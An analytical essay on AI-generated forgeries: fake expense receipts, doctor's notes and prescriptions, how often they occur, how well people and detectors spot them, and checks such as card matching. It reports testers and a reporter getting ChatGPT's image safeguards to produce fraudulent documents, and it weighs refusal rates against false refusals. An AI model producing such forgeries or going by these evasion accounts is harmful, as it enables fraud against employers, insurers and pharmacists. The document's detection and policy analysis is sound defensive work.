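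The addendum shows that stricter safeguards can also block more legitimate requests. OpenAI tested the system on thousands of adversarial conversations, in which testers had tried to get round the safeguards, and scored it on avoiding unsafe images and on avoiding false refusals. With filters on the request and the finished image, it scored 0.955 for safety and 0.941 for avoiding false refusals. When the chat model could also refuse requests, the safety score rose to 0.971, but the score for avoiding false refusals fell to 0.856. On prompts meant to reflect ordinary use, the same change barely affected either score. Safety rose from 0.929 to 0.932, and avoiding false refusals fell from 0.996 to 0.993.

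These figures make OpenAI's worry about refusing too much look reasonable, at least for requests near the edge of its rules. They don't show how OpenAI should have handled receipts, because the results have no separate category for them.

### The same reply a year later

When reports of AI-made expense receipts spread in the autumn of 2025, OpenAI's spokesperson again cited monitoring on and off the platform, action against violations, creative freedom and C2PA metadata, according to Fox Business' *Workers using AI to scam their employers with phony expense receipts*. The wording closely matched OpenAI's statement to TechRadar that spring, before anyone had documented such fraud.

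In the spring of 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0, a much stronger model, and a reporter used it to make many kinds of fake documents for an article in The Atlantic, *Deepfakes Are Coming for Your Bank Account* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the goal "is to give users as much creative freedom as possible" while enforcing its usage policies. The spokesperson mentioned metadata again and said the new model had several layers of protection specific to images. The reporter was unimpressed, having just made more than 100 fraudulent images despite those protections.

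OpenAI's usual reply had become weaker because the images had improved. In 2025, an attentive clerk had a fair chance of spotting a fake by its arithmetic errors and floating letters, even after a screenshot had removed the metadata. A receipt that The Atlantic made with Images 2.0 added up the purchases correctly. It still had the wrong state tax, but a clerk would need to know the tax rate to notice. On 19 May 2026, nearly 14 months after the first receipts, OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it was adding Google's SynthID watermark to its images alongside the metadata.

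## AI-made receipts in expense claims and whether anyone can spot them

By the time OpenAI added a watermark to its images in May 2026, AI was producing most of the fake receipts caught by AppZen, which sells software that audits expense claims for large companies. None of the fraudulent documents AppZen flagged in March 2025 were AI-made, but by mid-May 2026 the share was 70.8%, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026). The article reports that 745 employees at 174 companies submitted 1,471 AI-made receipts, claiming a total of $148,143.

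### What the AppZen figures measure

The 70.8% is a share of the fakes AppZen flagged, not of all expense claims. Kunal Verma, AppZen's chief technology officer, says in Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* that fake receipts of every kind are still an "extremely small percentage" of what employees submit. PYMNTS wrongly calls the figure a share of expense fraud in its headline, but expense fraud also includes personal shopping claimed with a genuine receipt. If the percentage and the count of 1,471 cover the same batch, AppZen flagged about 2,080 fakes (1,471 ÷ 0.708), and about 600 of them came from older methods such as online templates.

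AppZen's starting figure covers a month in which hardly anyone could have used OpenAI's image generator, because it came out on the 25th. AppZen then began building a tool to detect chatbot-made receipts, The Star reports. A better detector will flag more AI receipts even if employees submit no more of them.

Two figures from the autumn of 2025 also differ. AI-made receipts were about 14% of the fraudulent documents AppZen caught that September, according to a Financial Times report cited in ICAEW's *Expenses fraud* (2025). But in a New York Times article that The Star carried the same month, AppZen put the share at about 30% of fraudulent receipts. The gap may exist because "documents" could include invoices and bank statements. On either figure, the share had more than doubled by the following May.

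Other companies report much lower numbers because they count AI fakes as a share of all receipts. SAP Concur, which also sells expense software, says its auditing tool has flagged about 1% of the receipts it reviewed as potentially AI-generated. Expensify told The New York Times that it detects hundreds of AI fakes a month among millions of receipts, which is fewer than one in 2,000. SAP Concur's rate is at least 20 times Expensify's, but some of the receipts it flags may be genuine. Even if there were no fakes, a tool that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine receipts would produce the same rate.

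The companies also disagree about whether AI has increased expense fraud or only changed how people commit it. SAP Concur's Chris Juneau says AI "isn't increasing the frequency of expense fraud". AppZen said in September 2025 that it was catching about 30% more fraudulent receipts than in May 2024, though better detection could explain some of that increase. Mason Wilder, research director of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, has heard from members that AI is directly adding to the volume of fraud.

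Software from Ramp, another expense-software company, flagged more than $1 million in fraudulent invoices within 90 days, a figure that often appears beside AppZen's. Invoices are bills from suppliers, and neither ICAEW nor PYMNTS says that AI made these, so the figure is weak evidence about employees' receipts.

### Why small claims get through

The AI-made receipts in AppZen's count averaged about $101 each ($148,143 ÷ 1,471), compared with $182 for older template-based fakes. The typical AI fake is smaller still, because a few large claims raise the average. TechFinitive's *Real vs fake receipts* gives a median of around $32, which it credits to the economist James Broughel. If that median describes the same receipts, the cheaper half accounts for at most $23,600 of the total, or 16%.

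Many companies approve small claims automatically. AppZen itself has advised customers to consider checking receipts for meals, gifts and travel only above $75, because auditors waste time on smaller ones. That advice makes financial sense if a person does the checking. Suppose a clerk who costs $30 an hour spends five minutes on each receipt, and one receipt in 100 is a $32 fake. For every 100 receipts, the employer would spend $250 on wages to save $32.

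Verma believes employees choose these amounts to stay below approval limits. Some surely do, but $32 is also roughly what lunch or a taxi costs, so people faking ordinary expenses would produce similar totals anyway. Comparing these amounts with the median genuine receipt would help settle this.

Losses add up when one person submits fake receipts repeatedly. Treasury News Network describes an employee who submitted 45 of them, averaging just under $50 each, for a total of about $2,200. The largest total for one person was $12,900. AppZen also caught a batch of AI-made receipts for flights and hotels in Bangkok, and the company's investigation found that the employee had never been there. A clerk who reviews small claims one at a time has little reason to question any of them, but software that keeps the whole history can spot how they add up.

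### Invented dinners and lost receipts

A survey by Emburse, another seller of expense software, suggests that AI-made receipts are far more common than these companies' detection figures imply. Atomik Research questioned 1,000 professionally employed adults in the United States and 1,000 in the United Kingdom online between 5 and 8 May 2026. Of the American respondents, 19% said they had used AI to invent a purchase, 15% to inflate the value of a real one and 6% to replace a receipt they had lost, which together make up the 40% in Emburse's announcement. PYMNTS describes the 19% as a share of the employees who had made fake receipts, but the three figures add up to 40% only if they are shares of all the American respondents.

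TechFinitive reports 34% for the two countries combined. Since the samples were the same size, the British figure must be about 28%.

An invented dinner costs the employer the whole claim, and an inflated one costs it the difference. An employee who replaces a lost receipt may receive only money the company owed anyway, but the replacement is still a false document because the employer thinks the restaurant issued it. A clerk can't tell from the image which of the three it is. AppZen can't easily tell either, so some of the $148,143 may be money that employees had really spent.

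Anant Kale, AppZen's chief executive, told The New York Times that an employee's first fake receipt commonly covers a legitimate expense, and that people who aren't caught do it again. An employer could remove one reason for that first fake, a lost receipt, by accepting a card statement or a signed note instead.

The 40% figure is hard to trust. Emburse also reported that 9% of respondents had built their own AI tools to generate fake receipts, which seems high. Some people click through online surveys without reading the questions, and that may have raised all of these figures. The survey's 3-point margin of error accounts only for chance in who was sampled. Emburse and AppZen both gain customers when finance departments worry about fake receipts, and Emburse calls AI-powered prevention and detection "the only effective defense" in its release. The survey is still useful evidence that all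 three motives exist, which AppZen's count cannot show.

### Judging a receipt by its looks

The first detection experiments used images from roughly the same generation of ChatGPT that made the viral steakhouse receipt. For *GPT4o-Receipt*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) collected 935 receipts made with OpenAI's models and 300 photographs of genuine ones. Thirty people each rated about 100 images for realism on a scale from 1 to 5, typically spending 14 seconds on each. Five AI models each classified every image as AI-made or genuine.

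People gave the AI receipts an average score of 2.60 and the genuine ones 4.47, a wider gap than any of the models produced. The researchers counted any score of 3 or below as a verdict of "AI-made", a cut-off they had chosen in advance. They did not ask people whether a receipt was fake.

The first two columns of figures below come from the experiment. The last column applies those error rates to a hypothetical employer whose receipts are 1% AI-made, because three-quarters of the images in the experiment were fakes, a higher share than in any real expense system.

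| Who judged | AI receipts caught | Genuine receipts wrongly flagged | Share of flags that would be correct if 1% of receipts were AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% | 26% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% | 9% |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% | 6% |
| People (inferred from ratings) | 77.0% | 12.0% | 6% |

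At the rates in Claude's row, if 100 of 10,000 receipts were fake, Claude would catch 97 of them but also flag 693 of the 9,900 genuine ones. About seven out of eight flagged employees would have done nothing wrong. Gemini misses more fakes but would be the better choice for an employer that questions everyone who is flagged. All five models are older, and stronger ones have appeared since, but any detector that wrongly flags a few percent of genuine receipts will flag mostly innocent employees while fakes are rare.

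Zhang and colleagues conclude that people see the flaws in AI receipts better than the models do but detect fewer of the fakes. The comparison favours the models, because the human annotators were told to judge appearance only, while the models also checked the sums and the shop's details. On the paper's main measure, the F1 score, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flags that are correct, people scored 0.852, behind Gemini's 0.890 and Claude's 0.975. The ranking depends partly on which ratings count as "AI-made". If a rating of 4 also counts, people score 0.917 and overtake Gemini, though they then flag 31% of the genuine receipts. Only Claude beats people at every cut-off. F1 is a poor guide to performance on this collection, because a judge who called every image fake would have scored 0.862.

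The models' main advantage was arithmetic. The researchers had specified receipts whose prices added up, but the image generator often changed the figures. Claude flagged an arithmetic error on 97.2% of the AI receipts and Gemini on 85.9%, though the researchers did not check each of these reports. A subtotal of $24.99 for items that total $24.74 looks normal at a glance, and few people would add up ten prices in 14 seconds.

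Wrong sums are already becoming a less reliable clue, as The Atlantic's correctly totalled receipt from ChatGPT Images 2.0 showed. Zhang and colleagues estimated how well models would detect fake receipts without them by discarding every verdict based on arithmetic alone. Claude's F1 score fell only to 0.918 and Gemini's to 0.840, because the models had also detected other flaws, such as implausible addresses and goods that the shop wouldn't sell. But the estimate uses the same old images, and a generator that gets its sums right will probably make fewer of the other mistakes too.

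In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef of the Université de Montréal tested whether people can spot AI-generated photographs when they know that some are fake. They showed each of 136 people without forensic training ten real and ten AI-generated photographs of the kind that turn up in small legal disputes. Participants answered "real", "synthetic" or "unsure" for each one. The AI-generated images came from six generators, all newer than the one in the receipt study.

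People had more trouble with receipts than with any of the other nine categories, which included damaged cars and spoiled food. Participants caught 70.9% of the fake receipts, slightly less than for car and environmental damage but more than for any other category. But they also called 51.3% of the genuine receipts fake, apparently because they had become suspicious of receipts in general. An accounts department that judged receipts this way would wrongly suspect about half of its honest colleagues. Looking for longer didn't seem to help. Across all categories, the fastest fifth of answers were 72.0% correct and the slowest fifth 60.6%, probably because people spent longest on the images they couldn't decide about.

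The four AI models that Tan and colleagues tested made the opposite mistake. They never flagged a genuine image, but they missed most fakes from the better generators. On average they caught 14.8% of the images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and 5.9% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. The strongest model, Gemini 3 Flash, did best on receipts, judging 90% of them correctly. It flagged none of the genuine receipts, but there were only 20, so its true false-alarm rate could statistically be as high as 14%.

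Some professionals trust their eyes more than these results justify. Ian Pay, head of data analytics and tech at ICAEW, said in November 2025 that he had yet to see an AI-made receipt "that would genuinely fool me". He looks for missing tax numbers and for wear that is too even. But he would have taken any receipt that did fool him for a genuine one, so he couldn't have counted it. Juneau's advice to SAP Concur's customers is "do not trust your eyes". The company has a commercial interest in that advice because it sells an alternative to checking by eye, but the advice agrees better with the Montréal experiment than Pay's confidence does.

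### Genuine documents with a few details changed

An employee may have AI change only part of a real receipt, as Raphael Chenol did with his French steakhouse bill. Most of the image is then authentic, so there is less for a detector to find.

*When the Forger Is the Judge* (2026), by Wu, Zhou and colleagues, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 can recognise its own alterations. The researchers had the model replace small areas, such as totals, dates and transaction numbers, in receipts and business forms in several languages. They made 3,066 altered documents, according to the dataset's listing by Scam AI, a company that builds fraud detectors. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can't Detect Them, Researchers Warn* reports that people identified the fakes 50.1% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, and that GPT-Image-2 classified its own fakes as genuine nearly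 85% of the time.

The second result makes sense because an image model keeps no record of the pictures it has generated, so it has to assess them from the pixels, as a person would. It has also learned to match a new patch to the lighting and texture around it, so it would tend to avoid any mismatch it could easily detect. An employer therefore gains little by asking a chatbot whether it made a receipt. OpenAI's public checking page avoids this weakness because it looks for the company's marks instead.

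Specialised detectors also struggled with this kind of change, at least at first. *AIForge-Doc* (2026), an earlier benchmark from the same group, contains 4,061 documents altered with AI models from Google and Ideogram. A detector's score is how often it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine document, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. TruFor, a tool for finding edits in photographs, scored 0.751. DocTamper, built for altered documents, scored 0.563, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.509.

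Part of the difficulty is that AI-generated images of documents are harder to detect than those of ordinary scenes. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran 545 existing photographs of documents, including receipts and tickets, and 545 of ordinary scenes through the same image generators, then tested six detectors on the results. The detectors' average score was about 0.07 lower for documents, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. The strongest detector, DDA, caught 73% of the generated scenes but only 59% of the generated documents when set to accept 95% of real images.

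Fu and colleagues traced the problem to blank space. A receipt is mostly plain paper, unlike a street scene, which has texture nearly everywhere, and the traces a generator leaves are concentrated around the letters. Many detectors examine only a crop from the centre of the image, which may contain little text. Training detectors on documents reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The team has built a larger collection for this purpose, AIGDoc, with 27,000 AI-generated images from 13 methods.

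Detection software may yet catch up with the newest image generators. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports a detector with 95.77% accuracy on a set of GPT-Image-2 pictures that many older tools failed to detect. Those were general images, though. On a set of altered receipts, the same detector scored 81.7, while a tool designed for documents scored 92.1. An employer choosing a product would want test results on receipts like its own, including how many genuine receipts the product flags.

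### What loan processors noticed

Clerks who handle paperwork for a living might spot forgeries better than volunteers in an online experiment. The closest evidence comes from lending. For *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) hired three freelancers who had reviewed loan applications. Each received one applicant's bank statements, payslips, tax forms and similar documents, and had to record any concerns about each file. The freelancers knew the work was for research but not that every file was forged.

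The researchers had started with 47 genuine documents belonging to one of them. AI agents replaced the name, address and account numbers with those of three invented applicants, and left the amounts, dates and balances unchanged. This introduced some mismatched numbers, so a statement might show one account number in its summary and another further down. The researchers knew about these mismatches and kept them.

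The reviewers returned 132 judgements and passed 115 of the files as clear. Only 14 judgements (10.6%) raised a concern that the alterations had caused, and all 14 came from mismatched identifiers. The reviewers also commented on appearance, such as transactions that looked cropped or backgrounds that looked inconsistent, but the genuine statements had the same features. Three other files raised suspicion because of details that were also in the originals, including a brokerage account that really was empty.

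The reviewers caught the problem in 9 of 23 files where two numbers in the same document disagreed, but in only 5 of 78 where a number disagreed only with another document in the package. This is probably because someone working through a stack one file at a time would have to remember a tax number from twenty pages earlier. Software can compare all the numbers in moments.

Three reviewers are too few to estimate how often loan processors in general miss forgeries. One of them corrected a mislabelled spreadsheet afterwards, which changed 18 judgements from "suspicious" to "clear". The packages contained no genuine files, so the study can't show how often the reviewers would have doubted an honest applicant. They also weren't making real lending decisions, and a lender might have contacted the bank before approving a loan.

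The authors work for or with Scam AI, as does the corresponding author of the GPT4o-Receipt study, and the company lists the dataset of GPT-Image-2 alterations among its own. Scam AI's business benefits from findings that people fail to spot forgeries. But GPT4o-Receipt also found that an ordinary chatbot could outperform people without any specialised product, so the company's research isn't simply an advertisement. The Montréal experiment, whose authors come from university law faculties, also found people unreliable.

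### Checks that do not depend on looks

An employer can avoid most of these difficulties by checking whether the purchase happened. When an employee pays with a company card, the merchant's card terminal creates a record that reaches the employer through the bank, so the employee can't alter it. Software then compares the receipt's date, merchant and total with the card transaction to find receipts that have no matching payment or an inflated total.

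The same record helps an honest employee who has lost a receipt, because it shows that the payment took place. A film audience, unlike an employer, will never compare a prop receipt with bank records. Metadata, watermarks and wrong sums still expose some fakes, so PYMNTS goes too far in calling card matching the only defence left. But it is the only check described here that should work equally well against a flawless image.

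Checking receipts against card records works much less well when employees pay with their own money and claim it back. The company then has no card record, and people can alter bank statements too, as the loan study shows. Some employers have responded by ending reimbursement. TechFinitive gives the example of Sofidel, a tissue-paper manufacturer with 7,000 employees in 17 countries, which switched to prepaid cards from Soldo. The article relies heavily on Soldo, the card provider, for its account of the problem. A small firm whose staff rarely travel may find that switching causes more trouble than the fraud does.

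Employers can also check a receipt against what they already know. Esther Phillips, a lawyer quoted by ICAEW, suggests comparing claims with employees' diaries and past spending. A dinner in Leeds looks odd if the diary says the employee was in Bristol. Schneier (2025), in *Faking Receipts with AI*, quotes a description of software that looks for the same waiter's name or the same time on several receipts, and compares them with details of the trip. This can catch a person who makes many fakes, because a generator tends to repeat details, but a single fake lunch receipt from a real business trip may pass all these checks.

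An employer can also check a receipt with the business named on it. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) recommends confirming a notice with the institution that supposedly issued it, and suggests matching the effort to the decision at stake. Calling a restaurant is reasonable for a $900 banquet but excessive for a $12 sandwich. According to ICAEW, some companies are testing digital receipts sent directly from the shop's system to the employer's. These would make the call unnecessary, but only if shops take part, and a small café may have no reason to.

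None of these methods can show why somebody spent the money. In Emburse's survey, 27% of the American workers admitted passing off personal purchases as business expenses because of their finances. An employee who claims a family dinner as a client meeting has a genuine receipt and a matching card payment, and lies only about who the guests were.

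## Doctor's notes and prescriptions

An employer can check a restaurant receipt against a card payment but has no similar record for back pain, so they have to rely on a doctor's note, usually a sheet of paper or a photo of one. Pharmacists also rely on a doctor's word, but they have more ways to confirm it and more reason to, because a prescription can be used to obtain opioids.

### The Atlantic's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0

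In the spring of 2026, about a week after OpenAI released Images 2.0, a reporter for The Atlantic used ChatGPT to make 100 or so false images with little effort, including doctor's notes, vaccination cards, medical test results and prescriptions for opioids and ADHD medication. OpenAI responded with the statement about creative freedom quoted earlier. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) lists dense text, which is common in medical paperwork, among the model's improvements.

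The reporter found many of the images highly persuasive, with fully legible text and realistic shading. The prescriptions were less convincing because the handwriting, though legible, looked more like it was written with a stylus on an iPad than with a pen on paper. That flaw would matter less on a sick note, which may have no handwriting except a signature. British sick notes, called fit notes, can be handwritten, computer-generated or digital, according to *Fit note moves into the digital age*, a guide for employers by the law firm Irwin Mitchell.

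The reporter judged the images by eye and describes no attempt to use one, so the test shows what ChatGPT would draw but not whether a pharmacist would accept it. In the same test, ChatGPT updated an old boarding pass with the details of a new flight. The reporter was sure that the bar code would not have worked at the airport, presumably because there was no matching booking. A forged prescription has the same weakness wherever a pharmacist checks for a matching record.

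ChatGPT could draw medical documents well before Images 2.0. In 2025, The Decoder got the GPT-4o image generator to produce a medical note listing the symptoms of "Botti", its editorial bot. The note was effectively a prop, since its patient didn't exist. A Korean reporter went further in The Asia Business Daily's *Change the coffee price to 6,300 won*, having ChatGPT create a new patient's record modelled on a real one within minutes. Some fonts looked awkward, but ChatGPT quickly corrected them on request.

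### Certificates that reached an insurer or a court

South Korea also has the clearest case of someone profiting from AI-made medical certificates. In December 2025, the Busan District Court sentenced a man in his twenties to two years in prison for insurance fraud. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Created Medical Certificates with ChatGPT and Demanded Insurance Payouts*, he had ChatGPT lengthen the hospital stay on a genuine certificate, and forged other documents about an acquaintance's supposed football injury. Insurers paid him 150 million won (about $102,000) in 11 instalments over roughly a year.

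The payments began in July 2024, eight months before OpenAI released the image generator that made convincing paperwork easy to produce. The first certificates may have been text files, which ChatGPT could already write, or the newspaper may have simplified what the court heard. The press report is clear about the sentence and the sums, but not about how much of the work ChatGPT did.

The Korea Times' *Sophisticated AI-powered insurance fraud tests detection systems* (2026) describes the Busan sentence as the first prison term for AI-based insurance fraud. It also reports the case of a woman in her forties who filed 39 claims in three years, for conditions ranging from broken fingers to cancer. Alarmed by the number of claims, her insurer checked them against hospital records and found that she had used AI to fabricate seals and doctors' signatures. By then she had received 25 million won,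 an average of about $435 a claim. The article doesn't mention a trial.

Nobody knows how common this is. The Korea Times reports that South Korea's financial regulator counted 1.16 trillion won of insurance fraud in 2025. About 17% of it came from false medical certificates and inflated claims for hospital stays and surgery, but the regulator keeps no separate figure for AI. OECD's *South Korea Launches Task Force to Combat AI-Driven Insurance Fraud* (2026) is an entry in an incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Its AI-generated summary attributes losses of up to 9 trillion won to AI forgery. That is nearly eight times all the insurance fraud the regulator counted, so it is probably an estimate of total insurance fraud, including undetected cases, that the summary wrongly attributes to AI.

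A Tasmanian case has an official record but a weaker link to AI. A man failed to appear in a Hobart court on 16 February 2026, and his lawyer submitted a certificate stating that he was having major surgery. The court accepted it and adjourned. Police then obtained hospital records showing that he hadn't been a patient there at any time that year, and the doctor whose signature appeared on the certificate confirmed that he had not issued it. The man's partner admitted making it at his request. In the Supreme Court of Tasmania's *State of Tasmania v Christopher John Worker* (2026), the judge sentenced him to three more months in prison. The judge's only reference to AI was to "a suggestion" that it had helped to falsify the certificate.

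Another man had forged a certificate from the same hospital in 2023, apparently without AI. He changed the time of his visit to excuse a missed curfew, according to the Supreme Court of Tasmania's *State of Tasmania v Matthew Allan Ward* (2024). He also received three months, but the court suspended the rest of the term, as Pulse Tasmania's *Man sentenced to three months in prison for forging medical certificate* reports. The judge in the older case placed the offence at the lower end of the scale, while the judge in the newer one called it serious, mainly because the man was trying to avoid or delay a prison sentence and had involved his partner. The certificate's purpose seems to have mattered much more than whether AI was used to make it.

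These cases also suggest that a sick note can be a high-stakes document. The same hospital certificate might excuse a day's absence, postpone a criminal hearing or bring in an insurance payment of several thousand dollars.

### The thinner evidence from employers and universities

The evidence that AI-made notes reach employers is mostly unverified stories. Boing Boing's *Using ChatGPT to lie to your boss* (2025) relays a Reddit user's boast of getting a week off work with a COVID test faked in ChatGPT. Zee News' *Employee Makes HR Approve Leave With AI Generated Fake Visual* repeats a company founder's LinkedIn post about an employee who got paid leave with an AI-made photo of an injured hand. Both posters had an audience to entertain, and neither story names an employer or includes a document.

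Daniel Sokol, a barrister who advises students accused of cheating, says in Times Higher Education's *Fake sick notes ‘on the rise’ in student cheating cases* (2025) that clients increasingly show him fake doctor's notes, often made with Photoshop or ChatGPT, that they hope will earn them leniency. Many of the notes copy the letterhead of a real practice. He tells the students not to use them, so some presumably never reach a university. He doesn't say how many notes he has seen or how many were made with ChatGPT rather than Photoshop, and he describes no case in which a university ruled on one.

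Records may be lacking partly because nobody has to establish which software made a forgery. Once a clinic confirms that a note is false, the employer can dismiss the employee without asking whether it came from ChatGPT, Photoshop or a website. Court and tribunal reports about forged notes from 2025 and 2026 often don't mention AI, but the forgers may still have used it.

Forged notes were also cheap before AI. Britain introduced the fit note in 2010, and within two months a website was selling replicas for less than £10, according to Clarkslegal's *Beware of the fake fit note!*. The site marketed them for "novelty use only" while promising official-looking paper and a real stamp. That label served the same purpose as "for motion picture use only" on a banknote, but an employer would never have seen it. Fifteen years later, Sokol found certificates on sale for £10.99. Image generators have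 therefore saved forgers little money, though probably more time. A student who might hesitate to pay a shady website can now make a note alone at home.

### How employers check a sick note

British workers can certify their own sickness for the first seven days and need a fit note only after that, according to NHS Digital, so employers have no doctor's note to check for most short absences. Fit notes can also support claims for health-related benefits, so the government may rely on them too. A fit note must give the issuer's name and profession and the address of the practice, according to Irwin Mitchell. An employer can use those details to contact the practice if something seems wrong.

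In October 2026, an employer in Malaysia phoned the clinic named on an employee's medical certificate and learned that it was false, according to The Rakyat Post's *Fake MC Used Medical Officer's Name, Two Women Jailed And Fined RM3,000* (2026). The employee had bought the certificate through an intermediary. Police arrested three women, and a court sentenced two of them to five days in jail and a fine. The medical officer whose name and signature were on the certificate had to go to the police about a patient they had never certified.

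In Australia, an employer grew suspicious in May 2025 because a carpenter's new medical certificate had the same formatting and mistakes as one from February. The employer contacted the clinic, then dismissed him. The Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal, upheld the dismissal, as Master Electricians Australia's *Fair Work Commission* (2025) reports. HRD's *Worker resigns after sick-note probe, Fair Work rejects his forced-resignation claim* describes another Australian case, in which managers questioned a handwritten certificate because it named two people. A better image generator might remove mistakes like these, but employers could still check certificates with the clinic.

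Universities seem more reluctant to ask doctors whether a note is genuine. An anonymous university investigator told Times Higher Education that some institutions may prefer to "turn a blind eye" because they fear bad publicity or losing tuition fees. Sokol points out that staff can look up whether a doctor exists but must contact the doctor to verify the note, and he expects confidentiality to get in the way. This problem seems smaller than he suggests. Personnel Today's *Employers warned to be vigilant about fake sick notes* reports that the Medical Defence Union, which advises British doctors on legal matters, thinks a doctor can tell an outside organisation whether a note is genuine without breaching confidentiality. A university can therefore ask whether the doctor wrote the note without asking about the student's health.

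People in the Korean insurance industry told The Korea Times that hospitals should send medical data straight to insurers, so that patients have no document to alter. The same article quotes an official who admits that insurers may overlook inconsistencies in small claims. That can become expensive, since the 39 claims at $435 each total about $17,000.

A successful forgery usually costs an employer a modest amount. In a 2024 Singapore case, a software developer used Photoshop to alter an old medical certificate and received S$3,541 for nine days of hospitalisation leave. Her employer's head of human resources found the forgery during a routine check. The company dismissed her, she repaid the money and a court fined her S$5,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Woman fined ₹3 lakh after forging medical certificate* (2024).

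### What a prescription releases and who checks it

Forged prescriptions can do more serious harm than false sick notes because they can lead to fatal overdoses, while money obtained with a sick note can be repaid. The US Drug Enforcement Administration's press release *Former Nurse Loses License After Forging Prescriptions for Percocet and Oxycodone* (2026) describes a Kansas City nurse who forged opioid prescriptions on a colleague's pad. She pleaded guilty, lost her licence and can never again work at a hospital that receives federal funding. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Équipé d'un logiciel de fausses ordonnances* reports that a young man in France used purpose-built software to forge prescriptions in the names of 17 doctors and obtained codeine from pharmacies around Saint-Malo between December 2021 and March 2024. He received a one-year suspended sentence and had to repay €3,000. Neither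 account mentions AI, and the French scheme began before any public image generator could write a legible prescription.

Pharmacists can consult better records than most employers can. The Alberta College of Pharmacy, which regulates pharmacists in the Canadian province, tells them to compare a prescription with the patient's history in Netcare, the province's shared health record. They can also search by prescriber or drug in a database of past forgery attempts. The DEA recommends that pharmacists get to know their patients and local prescribers' signatures, and check how old the prescription is, according to Pharmacy Times' *CVS Pharmacist Catches Prescription Fraud*. A pharmacist who has often seen a doctor's real signature might well notice The Atlantic's stylus-like handwriting.

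One pharmacy's discovery of a forgery can also protect other pharmacies. Alberta pharmacists report attempted forgeries to their college and the police even if they didn't dispense the drug. The Ontario College of Pharmacists' *Forgery* (2026) states that a pharmacist who has dispensed a controlled drug on a forged prescription must report it to Health Canada within 10 days. France's shared alert system for pharmacists produced more than 15,000 reports of suspected false prescriptions in its first year, a figure the deputy Nicolas Ray cited in his parliamentary question to the health minister, *Protection des officines face aux trafics de médicaments et aux cybermenaces*. By contrast, an employer who discovers a forged sick note will rarely tell other employers.

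These checks still miss some forgeries. Alberta's college counted 18 recent cases in which someone obtained the drugs, according to CTV News' *Prescription forgery attempts climb across Alberta*. A Calgary pharmacist told CTV that forged prescriptions are becoming more common and are most often for oxycodone and other controlled medicines.

Electronic prescribing makes a picture of a prescription much less useful, because the pharmacy receives the order directly from the prescriber's software. By 2015, all 50 American states had legalised it for controlled drugs, partly to curb fraud with written prescriptions, according to Drug Topics (2024). But DEA's *Safe Online Pharmacies* warns that criminals have abused prescribing software to create fake electronic prescriptions, and that American pharmacies have filled tens of thousands of them without the named clinicians' knowledge. This kind of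 fraud does not involve image generators, so refusing to draw prescriptions would not prevent it.

Pharmacists' checks also don't help when the seller is dishonest. In February 2026, the All India Organisation of Chemists and Druggists warned that illegal online pharmacies were using AI-made prescriptions to sell opioids, psychotropic drugs and antibiotics, according to Asianet Newsable's *AIOCD flags AI-generated fake prescriptions for illegal drug sales* (2026). If so, the prescriptions are used to make the sellers' paperwork look proper, and the sellers, who are best placed to reject them, have a reason to accept them. The warning should be treated with some caution because the organisation represents chemists who compete with online sellers. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Prescriptions Enable Illegal Online Drug Sales in India* (2026) states the claim as fact in its headline.

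Stronger checks make a forged prescription less dangerous, but it is still more dangerous than a forged sick note. Suppose 50 people get false sick notes from an AI system, and every employer accepts them for one day at the Singapore developer's rate of pay. The employers lose about S$20,000 in total. Now suppose 50 people get false opioid prescriptions and pharmacists stop nine out of ten. Five people still get the drug, to take or to sell. These numbers are invented apart from the daily pay, but pharmacists would have to stop almost every forgery before the prescriptions did less harm than the sick notes.

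### What a story needs from each document

A novelist needs only the wording of a sick note, which appears in the book as a line of dialogue or a paragraph and needs no letterhead or signature. If a detective finds that a suspect was "unfit for work" on the day of a murder, the reader needs the date and perhaps the doctor's phrasing. Sokol complains of "undoctorly language" in his clients' fakes, and a novelist might reasonably ask an AI system to help make a note sound as if a doctor wrote it.

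A television drama needs a physical slip, but viewers have only a few seconds to read it. They should be able to see that it is a prescription, whom it is for and, if the plot depends on it, which drug the doctor prescribed. The doctor and clinic can be invented, and a cautious production would check that their names don't match real ones. If the handwriting looks as though it was done with a stylus, someone in the art department can write out the slip with a pen.

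Even a story about prescription fraud doesn't need a prescription that would work. A drama about a nurse who forges one might show her taking the pad, practising a signature and waiting at the counter while the pharmacist picks up the phone. The pharmacist is an actor following a script, so the prop never has to pass a real check.

Altering a genuine certificate is harder to explain as film work. The Busan fraudster and the man who missed his curfew both started with a real hospital document and changed the date or time of an event in it. A production would have changed the names instead, as with Raphael Chenol's altered steakhouse receipt.

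## OnlyFake, the ID seller that said its templates were for films

The website OnlyFake sold pictures of fake passports and driving licences for about $15 each, and its terms reportedly said that the templates were only for films, television and web illustration. The people who forged medical certificates in Busan and Hobart don't seem to have claimed that they were making a film. OnlyFake's creator, Yurii Nazarenko, pleaded guilty to an identity-document fraud conspiracy in February 2026. Because the site advertised for years, there is much more evidence of what its pictures were for than a chatbot can get from a single request.

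The site's other disclaimers are better documented than the one about films. Frank on Fraud's *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs*, a post on a blog about financial crime, says the indictment mentions one that limited the products to use "as a joke for friends". IAPP's *Website produces fake IDs using 'neural networks'* reports that when the site went offline in February 2024, its operators declared that all its images were "intended for legal use only". A business could honestly serve both film crews and practical jokers, so the different explanations prove little by themselves, and the features the site offered are better evidence.

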